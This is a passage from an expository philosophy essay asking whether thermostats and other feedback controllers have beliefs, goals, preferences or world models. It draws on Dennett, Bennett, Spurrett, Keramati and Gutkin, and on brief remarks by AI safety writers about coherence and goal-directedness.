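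Each addition reduces the number of other jobs that the device could do. A plain thermostat could regulate a water tank, but a system that recognises shivering people and buys boiler fuel would be useless there. It would also sense that it had been moved and react. Dennett borrows McCarthy's comparison with ciphers, in which a very short message may have two unrelated solutions but a long one almost never does. Similarly, the states of a complex enough system have only one workable interpretation, in practice if not in principle. The system's states are then about heat because they would not work in any other setting.

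Even if a thermostat had beliefs, they would not by themselves determine which boiler they are about. A belief about the boiler in this cellar could fit an exact duplicate elsewhere equally well, and only the thermostat's actual connection to this boiler makes the belief about this one. Dennett says the same of human beliefs. He sees "no magic moment" in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents the world. But he adds that the differences of degree are so great that we learn very little about how a person works from knowing how a thermostat works.

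The example explains well why a thermostat's states have so little content, but it is less clear that they are beliefs at all. An engineer can predict everything the thermostat does from the design stance, so attributing beliefs to it helps her almost as little as attributing them to the lectern. Dennett doesn't accept this as a reason to deny that the thermostat has beliefs, because whether a thing had beliefs would then depend on how clever the observer was.

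The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Dennett with the case of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, as engineers can predict a thermostat. He asked whether humans would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors using countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Only a description of what the broker believes and wants captures what these movements have in common.

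### One mechanism or many

A Martian who studied a single bimetallic thermostat would miss very little, because the strip cools, a contact closes and the heater starts in the same way every time. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned this kind of difference into a requirement. He counts himself in Dennett's camp, but he wanted a rule that would stop thermostats from counting as having beliefs and desires.

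Bennett starts by observing that physical and chemical explanations are more general than explanations by belief and desire, and can be more precise. Explaining by belief and desire because we don't know the chemistry is only a makeshift. A better reason to use such explanations is that they can bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett holds that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only where it unifies episodes in this way, a requirement he calls the unity condition.

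Suppose that an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement, so there is no need to mention wanting food. Now take an animal that runs, swims, climbs or digs, and that may do so in response to various smells and sounds. No single stimulus or movement runs through these episodes. What unites the situations is that in each of them there is something the animal can do to get food, and what unites the movements is that they tend to get it. (Bennett widens this to include situations that merely resemble ones with food in them, so that the animal can make mistakes.)

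A simple thermostat fails the condition, because one mechanism covers everything it does. This gives a reason for Searle's verdict, which Searle only asserted, and the reason does not depend on the thermostat being a machine. Bennett stresses that the condition concerns the pattern of behaviour and treats animals and artefacts alike. He also grants that a thermostat has the bare skeleton of belief and desire, since it does something because doing it brings about a certain result. An ordinary vending machine, which might seem to want coins, lacks even the skeleton, because nothing it does gets coins into it.

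### Several sensors and several heaters

Adding more parts to a thermostat is not enough to give it beliefs and desires of its own. For example, a controller set to 20 °C might average the readings of three thermometers and have a furnace, a heat pump and an electric heater. It runs one of them when the average is one degree too low, two when it is two degrees too low, and all three when it is lower still. Despite the extra equipment, one rule still covers all of its behaviour: the lower the average reading, the more heaters it runs.

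A thermostat can be made harder to fool and still follow a single rule. Suppose the room is at 17 °C and someone holds McCarthy's candle under one of three thermometers, raising its reading to 26. A controller that averages the three readings gets 20 and stops heating. A better-engineered controller that uses the middle reading gets 17 and keeps heating.

The answer changes when the device has several kinds of evidence and several ways of acting on them. Suppose it has a thermometer, a camera that recognises shivering, and a microphone through which people can complain of the cold. It normally starts the furnace, but if the furnace doesn't light, it starts the heat pump, and if a window is open, it closes the window with a motor. Different stimuli can now set it off and different outputs can follow, so the shortest accurate description, and the kind Bennett asks for, is that the device takes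 whichever available action will warm the room.

An engineer might object that the device still contains only a list of rules, such as "if the camera detects shivering and the window is open, close the window". Bennett says that even an animal with a completely rigid set of responses could in theory qualify, provided it is no accident that the responses all serve the same end. Otherwise, the fact that an animal has got food in four ways would give us no reason to expect a fifth. He thinks evolution and learning can each supply that reason. He also remarks in passing that one form of special creation would do, and an engineer's work resembles that. If the engineer included each rule because it helps to warm the room, we can expect the rules we have not yet seen to do so too.

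The elaborate thermostat therefore passes Bennett's test, but only to a small degree. It would still pass if all its sensors fed a single internal estimate of how cold the room was, because the test concerns the variety of situations and actions. An animal likewise would not fail just because its senses converged on one circuit in its brain.

If a device passes this test, we can also say when it is mistaken. Bennett discusses an animal that snaps up flies and occasionally a piece of bark of the same size. It may be pursuing flies and sometimes making mistakes, or it may be pursuing any small dark thing, in which case the bark is not a mistake. To decide between these, Bennett would look at the animal's other behaviour. If it also hunts flies in other ways, and always ignores bark in other situations, then flies are its goal and snapping up the bark was a mistake.

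If a candle is placed under a simple thermostat, we can say that it wrongly takes the room to be hot, or that it correctly registers hot air at the sensor. Nothing else in its behaviour favours either description. But if the elaborate thermostat resumed heating because its camera showed people shivering, we would have a reason to say that its states are about the room. Bennett and Dennett reach the same conclusion here by different arguments, because the additions that satisfy the unity condition also narrow down what the states are about.

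### Whose goal is it?

Suppose a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C. A householder chose that temperature, and an engineer designed the device to respond to the dial. On Searle's general view of tools, the goal is theirs and the thermostat only carries it out. But if a goal belongs to whatever put it there, then the goals of eating and drinking don't belong to animals either, because evolution gave them hunger and thirst.

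Dennett drew the parallel himself, in later work that Bennett discusses. He imagined a vending machine that accepts both US quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a balboa, but after its owners have used it in Panama for some years, the mistake is accepting a quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the difference must lie in what the owners want from it. Dennett thought that an animal's beliefs and desires similarly depend on what natural selection, which he called "Mother Nature", designed it to do.

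Bennett finds the parallel poor. Facts about evolution concern an animal's origin, but what the owners want from the machine in Panama has nothing to do with where it came from. He also points out that people ascribed thoughts and wants to each other for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. We can tell what an animal wants from how it acts in various surroundings, without knowing how it came to be that way.

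If Bennett is right, a goal's origin doesn't settle whose it is, and this holds for thermostats as well as animals. A householder can change a thermostat's set point, while natural selection can't change the goals of an animal that is already alive. But one can pursue a goal that someone else controls, as a soldier does when an officer chooses the objective and may later withdraw it. For Kenton and colleagues, who work on AI safety, the related question of whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether one takes into account the process that created it.

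### Selected functions

Some philosophers give history a larger role than Bennett does. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe an approach that Ruth Millikan and others developed, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. Fred Dretske looked to learning instead of evolution and held, roughly, that an inner state gets its meaning when an animal learns to use it.

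These accounts have the advantage of explaining how things can malfunction. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping, so it is failing to do what it is for. A thermostat with a stuck sensor is failing in the same way, because its makers kept the design because it regulates temperature, which this thermostat no longer does.

An ordinary thermostat gets its function from its makers. It has no biological ancestors and learns nothing, so neither natural selection nor learning can give it a goal of its own. A heating controller that tried out three heaters and kept using whichever had warmed the room would come closer to what Dretske had in mind. The link between its sensor and that heater would exist because the heater had warmed the room, not because an engineer had chosen that link.

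History can also seem irrelevant. Suppose that a strip, a switch and a heater came together by accident in a scrapyard and formed an exact copy of a thermostat from a shop. Only the one from the shop would have a function on these accounts, yet both would hold a room at 20 °C and return it to that temperature after someone opened a window. Selection and learning explain well how a controller came to have its set point, but we can check whether it has one without referring to them.

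### Self-maintenance

Others look for the source of a system's goals in what it is doing now. *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions for a genuine agent. It must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate this activity according to norms. They define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They think even very simple precursors of cells could qualify, and nothing in the definition restricts it to living things.

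It is hard to call a thermostat an individual, because we decide whether the furnace, or even the house, counts as part of the system. Barandiaran and colleagues cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that an organism has its own identity, whereas an artefact has the identity people give it. They argue that if every system needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

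The case for calling the thermostat active is stronger. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a bird gliding on the wind. The wind supplies most of the energy and the bird makes only small adjustments, but gliding still seems to be something the bird does. By the same reasoning, the thermostat's switch uses hardly any energy while the furnace does the heating, but this need not count against the thermostat.

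The condition about norms is the hardest for a thermostat to meet. In a body, as Barandiaran and Rama explain, the liver and lungs depend on the heart's pumping, and the heart depends on them. This mutual dependence, rather than an observer, sets the standard by which the heart does well or badly. A thermostat and its room don't depend on each other in this way. If the temperature falls to 5 °C, the householder suffers, but the thermostat is undamaged. The thermostat and the furnace also don't make or repair each other.

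The account offers another way to distinguish having a goal from coming to rest. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that goals take the place of equilibria in autonomous systems, which persist only while they are far from equilibrium. An animal that has reached equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, whereas a marble is still a marble after it comes to rest in its bowl.

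However, self-maintenance alone is too weak a condition. Some gas heaters have a safety valve that stays open only while a pilot flame heats a thermocouple, and the open valve supplies the flame with gas. This small loop sustains itself, but it is hard to see a goal in it. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that vortices and convection cells maintain themselves too. They distinguish living things by their more complex organisation, in which the system produces its own parts and actively sets itself apart from its environment. These further conditions exclude the pilot flame, but the account then depends largely on them rather than on self-maintenance.

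It may be too strong in another respect. A Pacific salmon swims back to its natal stream, spawns and dies. Spawning there is as clear a goal as any that biologists ascribe, but pursuing it does not sustain the salmon. Selected function easily accounts for the goal, since salmon that returned to spawn left more descendants. Barandiaran and Rama allow norms that come from a web of habits, which an animal maintains by exercising them, as well as norms that come from metabolism. But spawning does not sustain the salmon's habits either, because the salmon dies.

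### Keeping the levels apart

The two kinds of account can also disagree about the same feedback loop. Yudkowsky and Soares note, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that natural selection favoured biochemical feedback loops that kept organisms alive in the past, and that the same loops can kill in a new environment. Such a loop may still be doing what selection favoured, so it works properly on the historical account, but on the self-maintenance account it has gone wrong because it is destroying the organism. A biologist could measure the loop's set point, which may not have changed, without deciding which account is right.

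Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to warn against confusing levels of optimisation. An engineer selects the components of a thermostat, and the thermostat selects the "on" and "off" signals that keep the house within a temperature range. In the same way, natural selection favoured certain genes, and the chemicals those genes produce regulate a cell regardless of why the genes spread.

The distinction matters because goals at different levels can lead to different predictions. If the householders go away for a month and forget to turn down the dial, the house will be warm, as we would expect from the set point, even though their wish to save money would lead us to expect a cold one.

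## How a set point differs from a preference

Most householders would accept a slightly cooler house if it saved them enough money on fuel. A thermostat can't make that trade, because it has a target temperature but nothing in it specifies how many degrees a given saving is worth. This suggests that a set point is something less than a preference, even though one can always rewrite it as a preference.

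### One set point, many rankings

A preference is a ranking of alternatives that guides choice between them. Decision theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, meaning that any two alternatives are either tied or ranked one above the other. They usually also require it to be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A person with a circular ranking is easy to exploit. If she will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea, a trader can repeat the three swaps until she has no money left.

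A set point on a single scale easily yields a complete and transitive ranking. Call the set point T* and give every temperature T the score

u(T) = −(T − T*)²

Suppose a room's score is the negative square of the difference between its temperature and the set point. With a set point of 20 °C, a room at 19 °C scores −1, while rooms at 17 °C and 23 °C both score −9. Any two scores can be compared, and if one room scores higher than a second, and the second higher than a third, the first also scores higher than the third. A rule that assigns scores of this kind is called a utility function.

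The set point determines only which temperature comes first in this ranking. The formula also ranks 17 °C and 23 °C equally, but nothing in an ordinary heating thermostat supports that. The thermostat heats at 17 °C and stays off at 23 °C, and it never selects one temperature over the other.

Squaring the distance is a further assumption. Suppose an agent with a set point of 20 °C can have either 17 °C for certain or a coin flip between 20 °C and 15 °C. With squared distances, the certain option scores −9 and the coin flip averages −12.5, so the certain option is better. With plain distances, the scores are −3 and −2.5, so the coin flip is better. Both formulas have the same set point and rank all temperatures in the same order. The thermostat's mechanism determines the curvature at which the strip trips, but nothing in it favours one formula over the other.

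### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more general point that whatever a system does, it maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) illustrates this with a creature that merely twitches on the ground. If its utility is defined as 1 when it does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise, the creature maximises its utility perfectly. The same is true of a marble in a bowl, or a thermostat that overheats the house because its sensor is stuck.

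Shah was responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will have goals because competent agents must have coherent preferences or else be exploited, like the tea drinker. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he reasoned that every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

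Whether a utility function can describe a device's behaviour depends on what the function may take into account. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others. Suppose a device repeatedly burns fuel to take a room from 18 °C to 20 °C, then to 22 °C, then back to 18 °C. No ranking of temperatures makes every move an improvement, but a ranking of whole histories fits the behaviour if it puts this history at the top.

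The function u(T) is more informative, because it depends only on the temperature and we can write it down before watching the thermostat. If the house drifted to 12 °C while the heater had power to spare, the function would be wrong. But it adds no predictions beyond those we can already make from "the set point is 20 °C". To see what a preference adds, we need a case where the set point can't be reached and something has to select among the remaining alternatives.

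### Two loops and one machine

A dehumidifier in a cellar dries the air and also warms it, because the machine gives off heat. Suppose each quarter of its full power eventually makes the cellar 1 °C warmer and lowers the relative humidity by 5 percentage points. Two feedback loops control the machine, one with a set point of 20 °C and the other with a set point of 50 per cent relative humidity.

On a cold, damp day, the cellar would be at 16 °C and 70 per cent humidity without the machine. Full power brings it to the set points of 20 °C and 50 per cent. On a mild, damp day, the cellar would already be at 20 °C, but still at 70 per cent. The temperature loop has no error and keeps the machine off, but the humidity loop has an error of 20 points and turns the machine up to full power, which would heat the cellar to 24 °C.

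Each loop ranks every outcome on its own scale, but together the two set points rank only some outcomes. A cellar at 21 °C and 55 per cent ranks above one at 22 °C and 60 per cent because it is closer to the target on both scales. The set points don't rank 20 °C and 70 per cent against 24 °C and 50 per cent, because each is closer to the target on only one scale.

To complete the ranking, we need a rule for how many points of humidity count as much as one degree. Suppose that an error of 5 points counts as much as an error of 1 °C. We can then square the two errors and add them to get a total penalty for each setting of the machine. The last two columns of the table show the totals when the weight of one error or the other is tripled.

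| Power | Cellar | Cost, equal weights | Cost, humidity × 3 | Cost, temperature × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20 °C, 70% | 16 | 48 | 16 |
| Quarter | 21 °C, 65% | 10 | 28 | **12** |
| Half | 22 °C, 60% | **8** | 16 | 16 |
| Three-quarters | 23 °C, 55% | 10 | **12** | 28 |
| Full | 24 °C, 50% | 16 | 16 | 48 |

With the same set points, the setting that minimizes the total weighted error is half power if temperature and humidity have equal weights, three-quarters if humidity matters more, and a quarter if temperature does. Examining either loop wouldn't reveal the right weights, because each loop works perfectly well with the other disconnected.

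An engineer might avoid the question by adding the two loops' commands together. Suppose both loops use integral action, and one degree of error changes the machine's power as fast as 5 points of humidity error. The machine settles at half power, where the two loops cancel out. If the engineer now doubles the gain of the humidity loop, the cellar settles at about 22.7 °C and 57 per cent. On its own, the humidity loop would have reached exactly 50 per cent with either gain, so the gain seemed to affect only its speed. Once the loops share a machine, the gain also sets a price. (The arrangement is untidy in another way. Neither error ever reaches zero, so the accumulated totals in the two loops keep growing in opposite directions for as long as the weather lasts.)

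The joined system behaves as if it traded warmth against damp at a fixed rate, though nobody chose the rate and no part of the system stores it. This is at most a rudimentary preference. The rate exists only in how the two commands cancel, so the system couldn't use it to choose between two cellars, for example.

### Whether evolution favours preferences over drives

An animal has one body and many needs, so it constantly faces the cellar's problem. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that most animals manage without preferences. Spurrett sets out Sterelny's reasoning and then disputes it in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015).

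Sterelny starts by contrasting the outside world, which often misleads animals, with the inside of a body. A cuckoo's egg can look very like a reed warbler's, so the warbler benefits from combining several clues, such as the egg's size and colour and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. The parts of a single body gain nothing from deceiving one another, so natural selection should make internal signals such as thirst clean and reliable. These signals, which Sterelny calls drives, indicate that some bodily quantity has left its normal range, and they can trigger a suitable response directly. When two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority determines which one prevails. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of on thirst.

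Spurrett answers that a body's signals are less clear than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Information about temperature comes from several types of receptor spread unevenly over the skin. On the human nose, cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one, while the lips have almost none. A body has to combine these signals before it can use them to judge how warm it is.

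His second objection applies even if every signal is perfect. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink or eat, since almost all food contains water. These options differ in how much energy and time they take and in the risk of meeting a predator. An exact reading of the animal's thirst doesn't determine which option is best, just as an exact reading of the cellar's humidity doesn't determine how much heat to tolerate.

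Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, takes preferences to be inner states that represent the values of available actions, given the animal's present condition and surroundings. They need not be conscious or represent goals. Their function is to help the animal select actions efficiently. Evolution will favour them when the same body parts have several possible uses, when simple cues are a poor guide to what to do, and when the benefits justify the resources needed to build and run the system. A car's airbag meets none of these conditions. It has one use and one trigger, so weighing it against alternatives would bring no benefit.

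Fixed priorities require fewer resources than preferences, and some animals use them. Sea slugs would eat their own eggs if a hormone released during egg-laying didn't suppress feeding. The slug need not value its eggs, because egg-laying switches off feeding. Spurrett objects that fixed priorities "leave money on the table". If humidity always comes first in the cellar, the machine runs at full power and the cellar reaches 24 °C. Accepting 55 per cent humidity would make it a degree cooler, but a system that puts humidity first can't make that trade-off, however valuable the cooling would be.

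A system that does make such trade-offs needs a common currency. Calories won't do, because an animal is sometimes short of water or time instead. Spurrett concludes that the currency has to be more abstract than any of the needs it compares. He cites experiments in which monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two targets. Before each eye movement, activity in the neurons that controlled it varied with how much juice it was expected to bring. In other experiments, rats traded off sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain, and the researchers concluded that the rats must represent both rewards on a single scale. Spurrett claims only that a common scale is one workable way to make such choices.

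The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". Sterelny uses it to mean a representation of a goal combined with an ability to reason from means to ends, which he finds only in humans and perhaps a few other species. Spurrett means something much simpler, which he thinks even some insects have. He grants that if drives carry information about how strong a need is, they do roughly the same job as his preferences. The two still disagree about how often a fixed order of priority is good enough. That depends on how much an animal can gain from compromise, which has to be tested in particular species (even nematode worms choose between foods).

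Spurrett also denies that real preferences have to be complete or transitive. An omnivore may have a detailed ranking of foods and yet switch from feeding to fleeing when a simple threshold is crossed, without comparing the two. Nervous systems also tend to encode quantities relative to a shifting baseline, which can make an animal's choices inconsistent. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that representing the world doesn't benefit an animal unless it can also prioritise its actions.

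### Loops that set the targets of other loops

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William Powers proposed a way to build something like a preference entirely out of feedback loops. In his scheme, the output of a higher loop becomes the set point of a loop below it. For example, when someone drives a car, a loop that keeps the car in its lane sets a target angle for the steering wheel, and a lower loop moves the arms until the wheel reaches that angle. If a crosswind pushes the car sideways, the higher loop changes the target angle and the lower loop turns the wheel to match.

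A hierarchy of this kind can remove the conflict in the cellar if a third loop measures the discomfort of someone working there and adjusts the other two set points. On the mild, damp day it might move them to 22 °C and 60 per cent, and both lower loops would then have no error at half power. But 21 °C and 65 per cent, or 23 °C and 55 per cent, would also remove the conflict. Which pair the third loop reaches depends on how its sensor combines warmth and damp into a single reading of discomfort, so the sensor now sets the exchange rate between them.

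Powers's hierarchy explains how a set point can serve as a means to something else, which a wall thermostat's can't do without a householder. It also raises the question of where the highest set points come from. Powers thought that organisms inherit targets for certain bodily quantities, and that if one of these quantities stays off target, the hierarchy changes at random until the error shrinks. He called this reorganisation, and it amounts to learning by trial and error.

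### Reward as a shorter distance from the set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, make the exchange rate and the learning explicit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. The usual theory does not specify where reward comes from, but Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the body's set points.

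They describe an animal's internal state as a point H with one coordinate for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or body temperature. The set point H* is another point in the same space. The animal's drive D measures how far apart the two are:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present value of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, and the numbers m and n control how steeply drive rises with distance. If both are 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome that changes the internal state by K then brings the reward

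r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. With m = n = 2, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink that makes up all the missing water leaves a drive of 4, so its reward is 1. A meal that makes up all the missing food leaves a drive of 3, for a reward of 2. A juicy fruit that supplies 2 units of each leaves √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, for a reward of about 2.8. The animal should take the fruit, even though it satisfies neither need completely. If an animal with no deficits drank 3 units of water, its drive would rise from 0 to 3 and its reward would be −3.

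This is a preference in the full sense. It compares any two outcomes, its ranking has no cycles for an animal in a given state, and the learned values guide what the animal does. But the two set points alone don't determine which outcome is better. That also depends on the exchange rate between food and water, which is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the units. If we measure water in units half as large, the animal is 6 units short of water and still 4 short of food, so its drive is about 7.2. The drink now brings a reward of 3.2 and the meal only 1.2, which reverses their order.

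If drive is measured as straight-line distance and the animal has only one need, a unit of food is as rewarding to a slightly hungry animal as to a starving one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require the exponents to satisfy n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is short only of food has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. Cutting the deficit from 4 to 3 then brings a reward of 7, while cutting it from 1 to 0 brings a reward of 1.

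Their main theorem is that collecting reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the animal discounts future rewards, giving them less weight the later they come. The condition is necessary because each reward is the amount by which the drive falls. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 5 to 0 and stays there, while another's climbs from 5 to 10 before falling to 0. The first animal's rewards are 5 and 0, and the second's are −5 and 10. Both add up to 5, although the second animal came much closer to dying. If the later reward counts for 90 per cent of its value, the totals are 5 and 4, so the safer course earns more.

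Unlike a wall thermostat, a learner of this kind can also act before there is any error. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because it kept them closer to their set point. The simulation shows that the theory can account for the animals' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that brains compute anything like D.

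### The argument over "The Mind in the Wheel"

In 2025 the pseudonymous blog Slime Mold Time Mold finished "The Mind in the Wheel", a 14-part series that explains most of human psychology with feedback loops it calls governors. A hunger governor tracks the body's energy stores and sends an error signal when they run low. In the series' account, these error signals are emotions, and correcting an error produces happiness. Governors compete to control behaviour by voting for actions. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, replied that the idea is partly true but overstated.

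Byrnes agrees that people have innate drives and that finding out how they work should be a priority, but he doubts that the textbook loop describes them. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that helps regulate hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects eating, pain tolerance and the production of body heat. This is certainly feedback, he says, but it has a set point and an error signal only in a loose sense. Perhaps no single part of this circuit fixes a set point the way the strip in a thermostat does, and body weight settles where many influences balance.

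They also disagree about how a person decides what to do. In the series, governors vote directly for actions. Byrnes thinks the brain compares whole plans by a single estimate of their value, to which each drive contributes. Someone who is slightly hungry may stay at home because the small benefit of a meal doesn't outweigh the effort of going out. People also sometimes avoid drinking now so that they won't need a toilet later. The bladder has no error to correct yet, so it is hard to see why its governor would vote.

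Majority voting can also fail to produce a consistent ranking, as it can in elections. Suppose three plans rank A, B, C for satisfying hunger, B, C, A for thirst, and C, A, B for tiredness. A then beats B on two of the three needs, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Adding up how strongly each need counts in favour of each plan avoids this cycle, but only if all the strengths are on one scale. The series leaves open how its governors' votes combine, which is the step that turns separate set points into a preference.

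The series also objects to the idea of reward because nothing is always rewarding. For example, a tenth doughnut after work isn't rewarding even if the first one was. Byrnes replies that reward is a signal in the brain, not a property of doughnuts. Keramati and Gutkin's formula supports his reply, since it gives the same drink a positive value when an animal is thirsty and a negative value when it has had enough.

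Byrnes's weaker objection is that almost any pleasure can be redescribed as the correction of some error, so that laughing corrects a shortage of laughter. This is a good reason not to invent a governor for every pleasure, just as Shah's objection is a good reason not to invent a utility function for every twitch, but it doesn't count against a governor that experimenters can find independently. Finding one is hard, though. The series suggests testing for an iodine governor by seeing whether people prefer iodised salt, but Byrnes points out that they might like its taste or have learned that it makes them feel better.

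Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that AI systems built from governors would be safer than systems that maximise a reward, because control systems can be made very stable. Byrnes answers that maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so the difference can't be that one system maximises and the other minimises. He imagines a father who learns that a gangster will try to kill his children in ten years. The father is as much a product of feedback loops as anyone, but he will start to gather money and powerful friends. A set point leads to modest behaviour when it is easy to reach and hold, as 20 °C usually is.

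### A preference that no part of the system stores

Spurrett, Keramati and Gutkin all treat preferences as values that an agent represents. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) tried to produce a preference in an agent that does not represent values. They defined a preference as the strength of commitment with which an agent carries out a choice, and measured it by how well the agent keeps to that choice despite interference.

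Their agent was a simulated robot with two wheels, sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and a network of ten artificial neurons. Each internal neuron had two ranges of activity in which its incoming connections stayed fixed. Outside those ranges, the connections changed, which pushed the activity back towards them. So the feedback loops controlled the neurons' activity, and no set point referred to the lights. An evolutionary algorithm bred populations of 60 robots, selecting those that approached a target light while keeping their neurons in the range assigned to that light. When both lights were present during training, the non-target light blinked.

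Iizuka and Di Paolo then showed one successful robot 100 pairs of steady lights, with neither light marked as the target. The robot always went to one of the two and never stopped in between. It went to the same kind of light for long stretches and switched only four times. When the experimenters froze its connections after the 20th or the 50th pair, it stopped switching.

They tested the robot's commitment by interfering as it approached light A. If they swapped the two lights early, it turned and followed A to its new position, but if they swapped them when it was already close, it stayed with B. In another test they removed A and left B. For most timings the robot didn't go to B, although evolution had rewarded it for approaching any light that appeared alone.

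The robot's surroundings also affected how often its preference changed. It switched an average of 1.16 times in 100 pairs when the lights' positions varied, but only 0.25 times when each new pair appeared at the same angle and distance from it. Iizuka and Di Paolo also restarted the robot from saved states with the lights in many different positions, and found that its commitment varied over time. In some states it went to the same light from almost every arrangement, while in others its choice depended on the arrangement.

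Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that the preference arose from the interaction between the robot's network and its surroundings, and had no location in the robot. The experiment supports this for the one robot they analysed in depth, though they acknowledge that they imposed the two ranges of activity themselves. It is less clear that the result is a preference in the sense of a ranking. The experiment used only two lights, too few to test whether the robot's choices are transitive, and the robot never had to give up some of one thing to get more of another. It did persist in a choice, as something with a preference usually does, but Iizuka and Di Paolo say that the model doesn't capture an ability to appreciate the value of what one chooses.

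### Preferences without experience

People disagree about whether a preference would matter morally in a system that feels nothing. The blog Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that feedback loops make suffering possible and so give a system a claim to moral consideration. Byrnes doubts this and wonders whether the same consideration would extend to a bimetallic thermostat. One argument for his side is that welfare measures how good a situation is for someone from their own point of view, so a preference that nobody could ever become aware of has no weight. The preference need not be conscious at every moment, since people rarely think about their wish to stay alive until they are in danger. The opposing argument is that getting what one prefers can matter even if one never experiences it, as when a woman hopes her children will flourish and they do so after her death. But she was once able to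 care about her children, so the example doesn't show that a preference would count in a system that had never felt anything. If it did count, turning down the dial in a cold room would satisfy the thermostat as completely as heating the room.

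## Whether a controller needs a model of the world

A thermostat can hold a house at its setting all winter and then overheat it badly because the thermometer jams. In an example from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the thermometer sticks at 67°F, below the 70°F at which the heat comes on, so the heater keeps running. In the house from the earlier arithmetic, an 8 kW heater would eventually bring the rooms to 40 °C when it is 0 °C outside. A person would suspect the thermometer long before that, because she would expect an hour of heating to raise the reading.

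### What the stuck thermostat lacks

A thermostat cannot be surprised because it has no expectations. Yudkowsky and Soares find that it also lacks the abilities to predict, compare actions and learn. These abilities are separate, and an engineer could add them one at a time.

To make the device predict, she could give it a formula for how fast the heater warms the house. If the formula gave 71°F after an hour but the thermometer still read 67°F, the device could sound an alarm. It would still have only one response to a cold room. To compare actions, it would have to predict what the furnace and a heat pump would each do before starting either. Prediction doesn't require learning, because the formula could be set at the factory and never corrected, even if it was wrong. Learning doesn't require prediction either. The earlier controller that kept using whichever of three heaters had warmed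 the room never had to predict what a heater would do.

A world model is an internal state or structure from which a system can predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Planning means comparing the predicted results of several possible actions before taking one. A system therefore needs a world model to plan, but it could have one without planning.

### Why control seems possible without a model

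It is tempting to think that anything that reliably holds a quantity steady must contain a model of what it controls. The rule for a proportional controller suggests otherwise:

heater power = gain × (set point − reading)

Nothing in this rule represents the walls, the weather or the sunlight through the window. The controller doesn't measure or forecast these disturbances. It applies the same rule whether or not the rule is working, even on a day when the heater is too weak.

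The engineer had to know how the house responds to heat to choose the gain, but that doesn't put the knowledge into the device. Similarly, a shoe made from measurements of a foot fits the foot without predicting anything about it.

A thermostat seems to represent one fact about its surroundings, because its thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature of the room. But that reading does not predict the next temperature. The thermostat could be said to have an implicit model, though "implicit" often means only that someone looked for a model and didn't find one. The thermostat example shows only that control is possible without a model. Engineers also build controllers that contain models, and it takes experiments to find out whether a particular animal or neural network contains one.

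### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the view that a controller can work without a model of the world. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone designing a regulator must model the system it regulates, and that the brain must therefore model its environment.

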